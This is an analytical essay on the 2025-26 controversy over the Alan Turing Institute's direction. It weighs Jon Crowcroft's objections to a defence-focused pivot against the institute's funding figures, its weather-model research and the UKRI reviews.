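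In August, Chalmers argued in UnHerd (2025) that Britain had good reason to do its own research on drones, sensors and electronic warfare. A parliamentary committee had found few examples of military AI that got beyond small experiments, and Chalmers thought a well-funded defence technology institute outside the ministry might do better. But Chalmers doubted that the Turing would become that institute, because ministers do not choose its chief executive or set its strategy. EPSRC controls the core grant, and once ministers have approved the overall strategy of EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, they cannot by law interfere in individual funding decisions.

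### Crowcroft's objections

Crowcroft posted *How to reform a National AI Institute?* on his blog on 23 July 2025. He thought the critics wanted to commit the institute to a single area and use EPSRC's power over the core grant as a "big stick". He called this "asset stripping" rather than reform, meaning taking over a company, keeping or selling the valuable parts and letting the rest go.

Crowcroft agreed with his opponents that the defence programme was valuable. He wrote that it had "always been strong", at least as far as the public could know, while the institute's other work had "variable mileage". But he disputed that the other work was worth so little that the institute could drop it.

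Crowcroft's evidence was that banks, drug companies and other commercial partners kept coming back with more money, about £1 million a year each. He predicted that a defence institute would lose a large part of this income, which could later be checked in the institute's accounts. The public grant works out at £20 million a year, so five such partners would add £5 million, or a quarter as much again. Since Kyle had promised only to maintain defence research funding, it was not obvious what would replace the lost income.

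But repeat business proves less than Crowcroft wanted it to, because it suggests that the companies got a good deal without showing whether the country did. Chalmers had already pointed out that public money and cheap academic labour let the institute undercut commercial consultancies, and wondered why it was forecasting demand for British Airways flights and improving game recommendations for Samsung.

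Crowcroft also claimed that most of the staff "will not be allowed to work here", because Britain has too few AI experts of its own, much as it has too few doctors. This depends on the rules for security clearance, which are less strict than he implies. Foreign citizenship is not an automatic bar. The usual clearance for secret work normally requires about five years' residence in the UK, and the highest level about ten, though employers reserve some posts for British citizens. Crowcroft gives no figures for how many of the staff have lived in the UK long enough to qualify.

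Unclassified defence research may not need clearance. The defence and security programme paid for Crowcroft's own Maru project, and he and his colleagues described it in public talks and put their slides online. His argument is stronger when he says that the experts who could get clearance would often find it easier to join a technology company, where he says starting salaries are three to four times as high.

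The same doubt applies to his warning that a defence institute would have to turn away many of its visitors, who included PhD students from all over the country. The defence programme had shared an institute with visiting students for years. The visits would be at risk if the whole building became a secure site, but Kyle had not explicitly asked for that.

Access to data is a harder problem. Crowcroft wrote that the institute would lose a lot of interesting data because owners could not legally give it to people who won't say openly what they will do with it. He cites no law. British data protection law generally requires organisations to tell people how they use their data, but it has exemptions for national security, and a defence institute could still run an open project on hospital records. The trouble would come earlier, when a hospital decided whether to approve the project. A safe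 haven depends on that approval, and a hospital might well refuse it to an institute whose main customers are the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

He also expected the exchange of ideas between fields to end. He thought the institute's engineers made that exchange possible by carrying tools and techniques from one project to the next. His own work may offer an example, though he doesn't use it in the post. If Maru did influence the Turing's safe haven for hospital data, then research paid for by the defence programme helped medicine, which is the kind of benefit he was afraid of losing. The former employee who told Chalmers that people had little incentive to collaborate was talking about the academics, not the engineers.

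Finally, he said that the country would have "just another defense lab", perhaps a very good one, but nobody would know. And why, he asked, was there not one already, "e.g. in Cheltenham?" (Cheltenham is the home of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.)

Chalmers's essay gives a partial answer. Britain once had a defence laboratory, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, which was the government's biggest research body until Blair's government broke it up and privatised part of it. The Ministry of Defence kept a smaller research arm, which sent people to the Turing's Data Study Groups. If that arm is inadequate, the government could expand it or start a new institute. Neither would require turning a civilian institute into a military one, which makes Crowcroft's question awkward for Kyle. The best reply is probably that the Turing already existed, had a respected defence team and was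 receiving public money.

### "Who knew?"

Crowcroft criticised everyone else's plan, but when he raised the question of an alternative, he answered, "To be honest, I don't have one." He reasoned that nobody can predict where useful ideas will come from. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced the World Wide Web. Minix, a small operating system from the Netherlands, prompted a Finnish student to write Linux, which now runs most of the cloud. The BBC wanted a cheap, simple computer, and the company that built it went on to create ARM, whose chip designs are in almost every mobile phone.

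These are good examples of unpredictability, but they don't show that one institute should be broad. CERN is a highly specialised laboratory, and the Web began as a way for its physicists to share documents. The BBC was a broadcaster that wanted to teach people about computers. Both had fairly narrow purposes and produced something that mattered far outside them, which is a reason for a country to pay for many kinds of research in many places. A supporter of Kyle could add that the internet, Crowcroft's own subject, grew out of a network that the US Department of Defense paid for.

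His examples do support openness. Physicists outside CERN could use the Web, and a student in Helsinki could get Minix and learn from it. The American military network spread through universities whose researchers published how it worked. So his complaint that nobody would know what a defence laboratory had achieved is stronger than his complaint that it would work on only one subject.

Crowcroft's last example was the 2017 paper on the transformer. He asked who knew that it would lead to such harsh words about people who failed to predict the importance of language models. This is a fair defence of overlooking the paper in 2017, but not of overlooking language models over the next five years, when they were already in the newspapers.

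### Aardvark, Aurora and the finance research

The closest Crowcroft came to proposing an alternative was a list of work he admired. It began with two weather prediction systems, Aardvark and Aurora, both the subject of 2025 papers in *Nature*.

To make a conventional forecast, a weather centre first estimates the present state of the atmosphere by combining an earlier forecast with measurements from satellites, ground stations, ships and balloons. A supercomputer then uses the equations of fluid mechanics and thermodynamics to calculate how it will change, and further models, sometimes with human forecasters, turn the results into local forecasts. Other groups had already used neural networks for the middle step. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) describes Aardvark, which uses them to replace all three steps. Aardvark turns raw measurements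 into a forecast in about a second on four graphics processors, whereas the leading European system needs about 1,000 node-hours on a supercomputer, not counting the local forecasts.

Aardvark used only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, yet it was more accurate than the main American global model for many variables. It generally did worse than the European model over the first few days, then matched or overtook it on several measures. Its grid is coarse, with points about 150 kilometres apart at the equator. Its most promising result for practical use was in forecasting local temperatures in West Africa and the Pacific, where it beat a corrected version of the European forecast at every range up to ten days. Many weather services in these regions cannot afford to run detailed models of their own.

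Aurora is a larger and more general model. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to particular tasks (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). It matched or beat the standard European air pollution forecast on 74% of comparisons and ran roughly 50,000 times faster. It matched or beat the standard wave forecast on 86% of comparisons. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones up to five days ahead better than seven official forecasting centres.

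The institute had a real share in developing Aardvark but a very small one in Aurora. Cambridge researchers developed Aardvark with support from the Turing, Microsoft Research and the European forecasting centre, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fully AI driven weather prediction system could start revolution in forecasting*. Richard Turner, who led the work, is a Cambridge professor and the Turing's lead researcher for weather prediction, and the institute planned a new team under him to develop the system further. Aurora came mainly from Microsoft. Only one of its 18 authors, Turner, lists the Turing as an affiliation, and he also lists Microsoft and Cambridge.

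Crowcroft could fairly say that the institute contributed to first-rate deep learning in the years when its critics thought it was inactive. He would have more trouble showing that the work needed the institute, because the part-time arrangement that Chalmers complained about makes it hard to tell what Turner would have done with only a Cambridge job.

Crowcroft says less about the finance research. He mentions explainable AI (methods for showing why a model reached a decision, such as refusing a loan), fraud detection, and synthetic data, which are invented records that match the statistical patterns of real ones and let researchers work without seeing anyone's bank account. He chose all three because they are useful in other fields, and he saw fraud detection as a technique that could move from banks to hospitals. Chalmers had listed similar work, fraud detection for a telecoms project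 with Accenture, among the things a national institute should not do, and saw it as a job that a consultancy could have done. Crowcroft also mentions the engineers' safe havens and some recent work on small language models, but gives no results for either.

### From the staff complaint to the autumn programme

In August the institute's staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates the institute as a charity. According to The Guardian's *Staff at UK's top AI institute complain to watchdog* (2025), they warned that the institute was in danger of collapse because of the government's threats over funding. They also accused the trustees of failing to provide direction and the leaders of misusing public money. By 12 August the commission was assessing the concerns, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

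In an UnHerd article on 14 August, Chalmers attributed the complaint to people whose own projects were being cut. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't make the accusations about the trustees false. Chalmers also reported that Innes and Gurr had told staff they had no plans to change the institute's focus, and portrayed the institute as having decided to ignore Kyle's letter. The next day Innes and Gurr announced that the institute would "step up" its work on defence and security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). They added that it would continue work on health and the environment that served the government's aims and the interests of its private and philanthropic funders.

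Innes resigned on 4 September, and Kyle moved to another post in a cabinet reshuffle the same month. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not object to some defence work but called an almost exclusive focus on it "a perversion" of the institute's original mission (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, Times Higher Education, 2025). The government department replied that an institute so reliant on public money should expect ministers to have some say in its future.

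The programme the institute announced in October was broader than Crowcroft had feared. It included a new project to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber attacks, and the board had asked a retired air commodore, Blythe Crawford, how the institute could do more for defence. But Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) also lists health, cutting emissions, and forecasting weather, oceans and sea ice. Research on digital society and policy seems to have fared worst. Leaders had allegedly told staff at a meeting in September that ministers were not interested in it.

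Crowcroft's predictions were about an institute that worked only on defence, so the events of 2025 did not test them. The programme still included the weather research he had presented as the nearest thing to an alternative, although UKRI used its review the following April to press the institute further towards security and defence.

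## His ten-year retrospective of December 2025 and the reviews of 2026

On 4 December 2025, Crowcroft gave his talk on the institute's first ten years. Jean Innes was then serving her notice period, and the board was still looking for her successor. Two versions of his slides are online. Most of the proposals in them are only half a line long, so readers can only guess at some of the faults he had in mind.

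### Members, premises and machines

Crowcroft would have made the institute "fully inclusive from day 1" and not centred it on London, a focus Neil Lawrence had objected to in 2014. He calls the original set-up daft because five universities ran it while the rest had to wait, and even those five went on behaving like separate organisations. He blames this for trouble over intellectual property and spin-out companies. He doesn't explain how, but an academic on secondment has two employers who might claim an invention, and a project that draws on four universities may have five possible claimants, including the institute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records no material intellectual property from its existing projects and lists one company shareholding, 1.08% of Quaisr, a simulation firm.

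Letting everyone in would not have fixed all of this. In the earlier version of the slides, Crowcroft says the founding deal pushed competitors to work together but offered too little money to control how they behaved, so the incentives were mostly reputational. More members would have spread the same money more thinly. He also notes that some obvious candidates, such as Imperial, declined to join.

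By the time he spoke, the grant money was more widely spread. In 2019 the founders had received more than twice as much in grants as the newer members. In 2024-25 the five founders received £3.7 million out of £14.6 million, about a quarter. Exeter, which was not a founder, got the most (£1.9 million), and even Imperial got £342,000. But each founder still has a right to a seat on the board.

His next wish was for the institute to have its own building. It rents 2,305 square metres of the British Library, or 5.3 square metres for each of its 433 staff, not counting visiting fellows. Many staff presumably work elsewhere most of the week. Leases took only about 2% of the institute's spending, so cost is a weak argument for moving. Lack of space is a better one, especially since he thinks the institute's greatest strength is getting people together. But a separate building would be much easier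 to turn into a secure site closed to visitors, which he had warned against in July.

He would have left management and administration to the universities, which already have plenty of capacity for both. According to its accounts, the institute had spent £3.4 million by March 2025 on a new system for running its finances and operations, although every one of its member universities must already have had something similar. It also employed an average of 98 people in operational teams, compared with 144 in science and innovation and 175 in what the accounts call science support. But the institute would find it harder to look independent of a university such as Cambridge or UCL if that university handled its payroll and contracts.

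Crowcroft also wanted the institute to "have some compute", so that it could be a laboratory as well as a meeting place. The government put its AI supercomputers elsewhere. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first £250 million went mainly on two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. In 2024-25 the Turing bought £126,000 worth of fixtures and equipment in total. Its researchers can still use the national machines, which are meant for academics, companies and the public sector, but they have to compete for time on them.

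He ends this part of his list with a "proper advisory board". The annual report mentions a board of strategic partners that advises on the research portfolio, but no independent scientific board.

### "A grant with many conditions"

Crowcroft's angriest slide is about how the institute was funded. He complains that money came "in dribs and drabs" or in "unmanageably big drabs", and gives AI for Science and Government, a programme funded from a special UKRI pot, as an example of the second. He writes that the institute had a grant with many conditions, "not an endowment".

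The dribs are easy to find. The accounts for 2024-25 list income from the research councils and their sister bodies under a dozen headings, and the smallest is £25,952. For the drabs, the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* gives five years of figures:

| Year to March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
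| 2021 | £37.3m | £19.0m | £2.9m | £31.7m |
| 2022 | £51.1m | £35.0m | £2.7m | £39.3m |
| 2023 | £52.5m | £32.1m | £5.6m | £47.3m |
| 2024 | £45.0m | £21.9m | £9.0m | £53.0m |
| 2025 | £49.0m | £24.2m | £12.9m | £58.1m |

Government grants rose by 85% in a single year, then fell by more than a third over the next two. Spending could not keep up with the rise, and in 2021-22 the institute took in £11.8 million more than it spent. By 2024-25 it was spending £9.2 million more than it took in, partly because it was starting new projects before it had finished the old ones. Such swings in funding make it hard to hire good people. The institute also had to return £838,000 of one EPSRC award in September 2025.

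The core grant is steadier than he makes it sound. It starts at £18 million a year and rises by £1 million annually to £22 million in 2028-29. But EPSRC reviews it halfway through, and in July 2025 the technology secretary had threatened to review it with a particular result in mind. Crowcroft calls such interventions "noisy side channels from government" and says they undermine the independence of research.

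He would prefer long-term funding like that of Germany's Max Planck institutes, France's Inria, Spain's IMDEA and Italy's CNR. None of these relies on an endowment either. Their governments fund them year after year, and nobody expects their survival to depend on the next review.

This is hard to reconcile with one of the first things he read for the job, "How to build a bad research center" (2014), by David Patterson, a Berkeley computer scientist who had run several research centres. The paper is a set of commandments for anyone who wants to fail, and one of them is to put no limit on how long the centre lasts. Patterson himself closed each centre after about five years and started another, because computing changes quickly and researchers who begin again every few years get more chances at a big success. He also warned against spreading a centre over many institutions, which conflicts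 with Crowcroft's wish to include everybody. The two agree that people should share one open space and that outsiders should come in regularly to criticise the work.

Patterson was writing about a few professors and their students, who have a university to go back to when the centre closes. A national institute has leases, safe havens and a permanent staff of engineers. So one can accept his five-year limit for a programme but not for the institution, and two of Crowcroft's models, Inria and the Max Planck Society, do roughly that. Inria divides its research among project teams with limited lifetimes and evaluates them every few years. A Max Planck department often closes or changes subject when its director retires. For most of its first decade the Turing had this backwards, because the institute's own future was in doubt at each review while its projects accumulated until there were more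 than a hundred.

### What it should study, and say

Crowcroft asks why the institute has "only 4" grand challenges. The institute counts three (defence, environment and health), so he was probably including its fundamental research on AI for physical systems. He says that there has always been demand from finance and other fields, and that growth is a sign of life. Demand alone is a poor guide because, as Alex Chalmers had argued earlier in 2025, companies will always want cheap research.

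He also asks where large language models, AI agents and step-by-step "chain of thought" reasoning are heading, and contrasts them with neurosymbolic methods (which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules), Bayesian statistics and models built on physics. He attaches the words "explainable, affordable, sustainable" to the question, so his case is more about cost and understanding than about which method is cleverest.

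One of his highlights fits that case well. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project at the Turing on how small a language model could be and still reason well about a complicated task. The team trained a model to answer health queries from people's symptoms and medical history. It had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with an estimated 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The team controlled how long it could reason before answering, to keep it from stopping too early or producing irrelevant detail. The Alan Turing Institute says that the model ran on a laptop and performed about as well on this task as the best models of the time. That is useful for a hospital that can't send records to an American company. However, this was only one task, and small models do worse on general tests, according to the same report.

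He gives two more opinions under the heading "Speak truth to power". He calls data centre growth "environmentally unacceptable", though the earlier slides limit this to the UK, and he seems to think the government has been badly advised that it must upgrade the electricity grid for language models. He gives no figures for power, water or emissions, and whether the growth is environmentally acceptable depends a good deal on where the data centres get their electricity.

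The government has done the opposite. The science and technology department (DSIT) lists the first AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres, among the year's achievements in its 2025-26 annual report. In its 2025 plan for computing, the government promised more than £1 billion to make the national AI supercomputers twenty times larger by 2030. Crowcroft can consistently object to this and still want some computing at the Turing, because a laboratory's machines are tiny beside a commercial data centre, but he doesn't say how much computing would be too much.

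His second opinion is that "Autonomous weapons are unethical." He does not say whether he means any weapon that picks its own targets or only those that kill people without a human decision. He was not objecting to defence research in general, as his highlights include the defence programme's work on poisoning language models, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and a Data Study Group that located signal jammers from mobile phone data. Nothing that the institute lists under defence in its annual report is a weapon. But its partners include the Ministry of Defence, and the government wants the armed forces to use more autonomous machines, so a director who repeated his statement in public would have to justify it.

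### Edinburgh and the Common Crawl

An odd item among the highlights in the slides is Crowcroft's statement that Edinburgh was denied the chance to build the first large language model a decade ago because of the "cost of storage". The data were a few terabytes of the Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

The only source for the claim is his slides. He doesn't say who asked, who refused or when, so nobody can confirm it. Who refused matters most, because a refusal by the institute would support Tony Blair and William Hague, who said the Turing had missed language models, while a refusal by a funder would support Crowcroft's complaint about conditions.

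Edinburgh had people who could have tried. Crowcroft's reading list includes a 2014 paper, "N-gram counts and language models from the Common Crawl", by Christian Buck, then at Edinburgh, with Kenneth Heafield and Bas van Ooyen. They processed billions of web pages, removed duplicates, and produced what they called "large language models", including an English one built from 975 billion words and punctuation marks.

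These models worked by counting. To guess the word after "the cat sat on", a 5-gram model looks up every occurrence of those four words. If there are 200, and "the" comes next in 150 of them, the raw estimate is 150/200, or 0.75. Kneser-Ney smoothing then sets aside some probability for words that never followed the phrase, using counts from shorter phrases. The model helped with machine translation, but it could not carry on a conversation. It ignores anything more than four words back, and it can't use its counts for "the cat sat on" to predict what follows "the dog sat on".

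If "large language model" means what it meant in 2014, Buck and colleagues had already built one before the Turing opened. If it means something like ChatGPT, there were bigger obstacles than storage. In 2015 the transformer was still two years away, and training a neural network on that much text would have needed far more processors than disks. A few terabytes fitted on a handful of ordinary hard disks, although backed-up university storage costs more. Somebody may well have turned down a promising project for a silly reason, but that would not mean Edinburgh lost the chance to build the first modern language model.

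### The official reviews

Crowcroft says that the first five-yearly review was two years late and that its report was "badly ambiguous". The panel began work in May 2023, eight years after the institute opened, which supports his first complaint. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) partly supports the second. The panel had heard that single universities could have carried out the institute's programmes and that the institute had failed to work with every region, but it had also heard the opposite on both points. It said that nobody had defined how the institute should work for government, and left the institute, its funders and ministers to decide.

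The panel's conditions for further funding were much clearer. It wanted a revised governance structure, a statement of what the new strategy would do and achieve, a plan for carrying it out, and a five-year financial plan. It said the existing governance was one of the barriers to the institute playing a national role, because it still reflected the founding universities. It also said some researchers felt disenfranchised. Crowcroft makes much the same criticism. The panel also asked for core funding over several years and, like Crowcroft, particularly praised the research engineers.

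The institute changed its constitution in February 2024. Founders now nominate candidates for their seats, and the board chooses among them. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' trustees, and the independent chair has a casting vote.

UKRI published its midterm review over the Easter weekend of 2026, days after Douglas Gurr left as chair and a month before George Williamson was due to start as chief executive, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. UKRI's summary of the findings, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, reports that the reviewers saw "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They asked for stronger governance, more open ways of choosing priorities, a value-for-money framework agreed with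 EPSRC, and better representation of "key stakeholders" on the board.

They also wanted the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. This matches the proper advisory board Crowcroft wanted, though "reinstate" implies that the institute once had something similar and gave it up. The point about stakeholders is ambiguous. Crowcroft would be pleased if it means universities outside the founding five, but if it means government departments, it would give a formal say to what he calls a side channel.

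The 2026 reviewers disagree with Crowcroft about the institute's purpose. Their first recommendation is a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core", whereas he had thought four challenges too few. He could fairly reply that the official standard had changed. In 2024 the panel endorsed three challenges and wanted an independent, impartial institute that would act for the whole country's AI researchers. The Turing then dropped most of its projects to concentrate on those three, but in 2026 the reviewers found its strategy unsatisfactory and asked for one mission. They would presumably answer that working on three unrelated subjects with £20 million a year was never very focused.

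Williamson, the new chief executive, came from the government unit that makes gadgets for the intelligence agencies. According to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026), the institute's main focus is now to be national resilience, from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation from hostile states. After the United States temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Williamson concluded that Britain needs some AI it can use without anyone's permission. The institute can't match the budgets of the big laboratories, so the idea is to build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The Turing's laptop model is an obvious place to begin. Williamson wants this research for security, while Crowcroft wants similar research because of cost and the environment. Crowcroft's plans for 2026 included three proposals to UKRI, described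 only as "resilience", though he may well have meant the resilience of networks.

UKRI had asked for a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that reviewers now saw "positive progress" on value for money and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This is a clear improvement on April, though it falls short of a finding that the institute offers good value. The reviewers were also judging how well the institute was carrying out the government's plan, so their assessment does not address Crowcroft's objections to the plan itself.

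### His predictions and the accounts

In July 2025 Crowcroft predicted that a defence institute would lose much of its commercial income and many of its staff and visitors. The latest detailed accounts end in March 2025, before he made the prediction, so they provide only a baseline for checking it. The average number of staff that financial year was 433, down from 438, and there were about 40 active partnerships, nine of them "strategic".

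His figure of £1 million a year from each commercial partner is about right. Accenture paid £600,000, the drug company Roche £1 million and the air traffic control company NATS £1.5 million, an average of just over £1 million. The Gates Foundation, which funds his work on digital identity, paid slightly more than Roche.

Losing those three companies would hurt, but together they brought in £3.1 million, less than a quarter of the £14.4 million taken by the institute's trading subsidiary, which handles the defence and security partnership. Income from government contracts had more than quadrupled in four years, and most of it was probably for defence and security. Financially, at least, the institute was turning towards defence well before Peter Kyle told it to.

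His warning about recruitment is slightly better supported. In the summer of 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a fixed-term post in a new programme to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks, at £45,505 to £51,241 a year. If technology companies pay three to four times as much, as he says, the same person could earn at least £136,000 elsewhere without having to work in a secure building.

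Whether companies such as Roche and Accenture renew their current agreements will be a better test of his view than whether partners' funding falls after 2025. A fall alone would not prove him right, because income from research partnerships had already dropped from £11.4 million to £9.5 million in the year before Kyle's letter, and the trustees expected non-core grants to shrink for a while as old projects ended.
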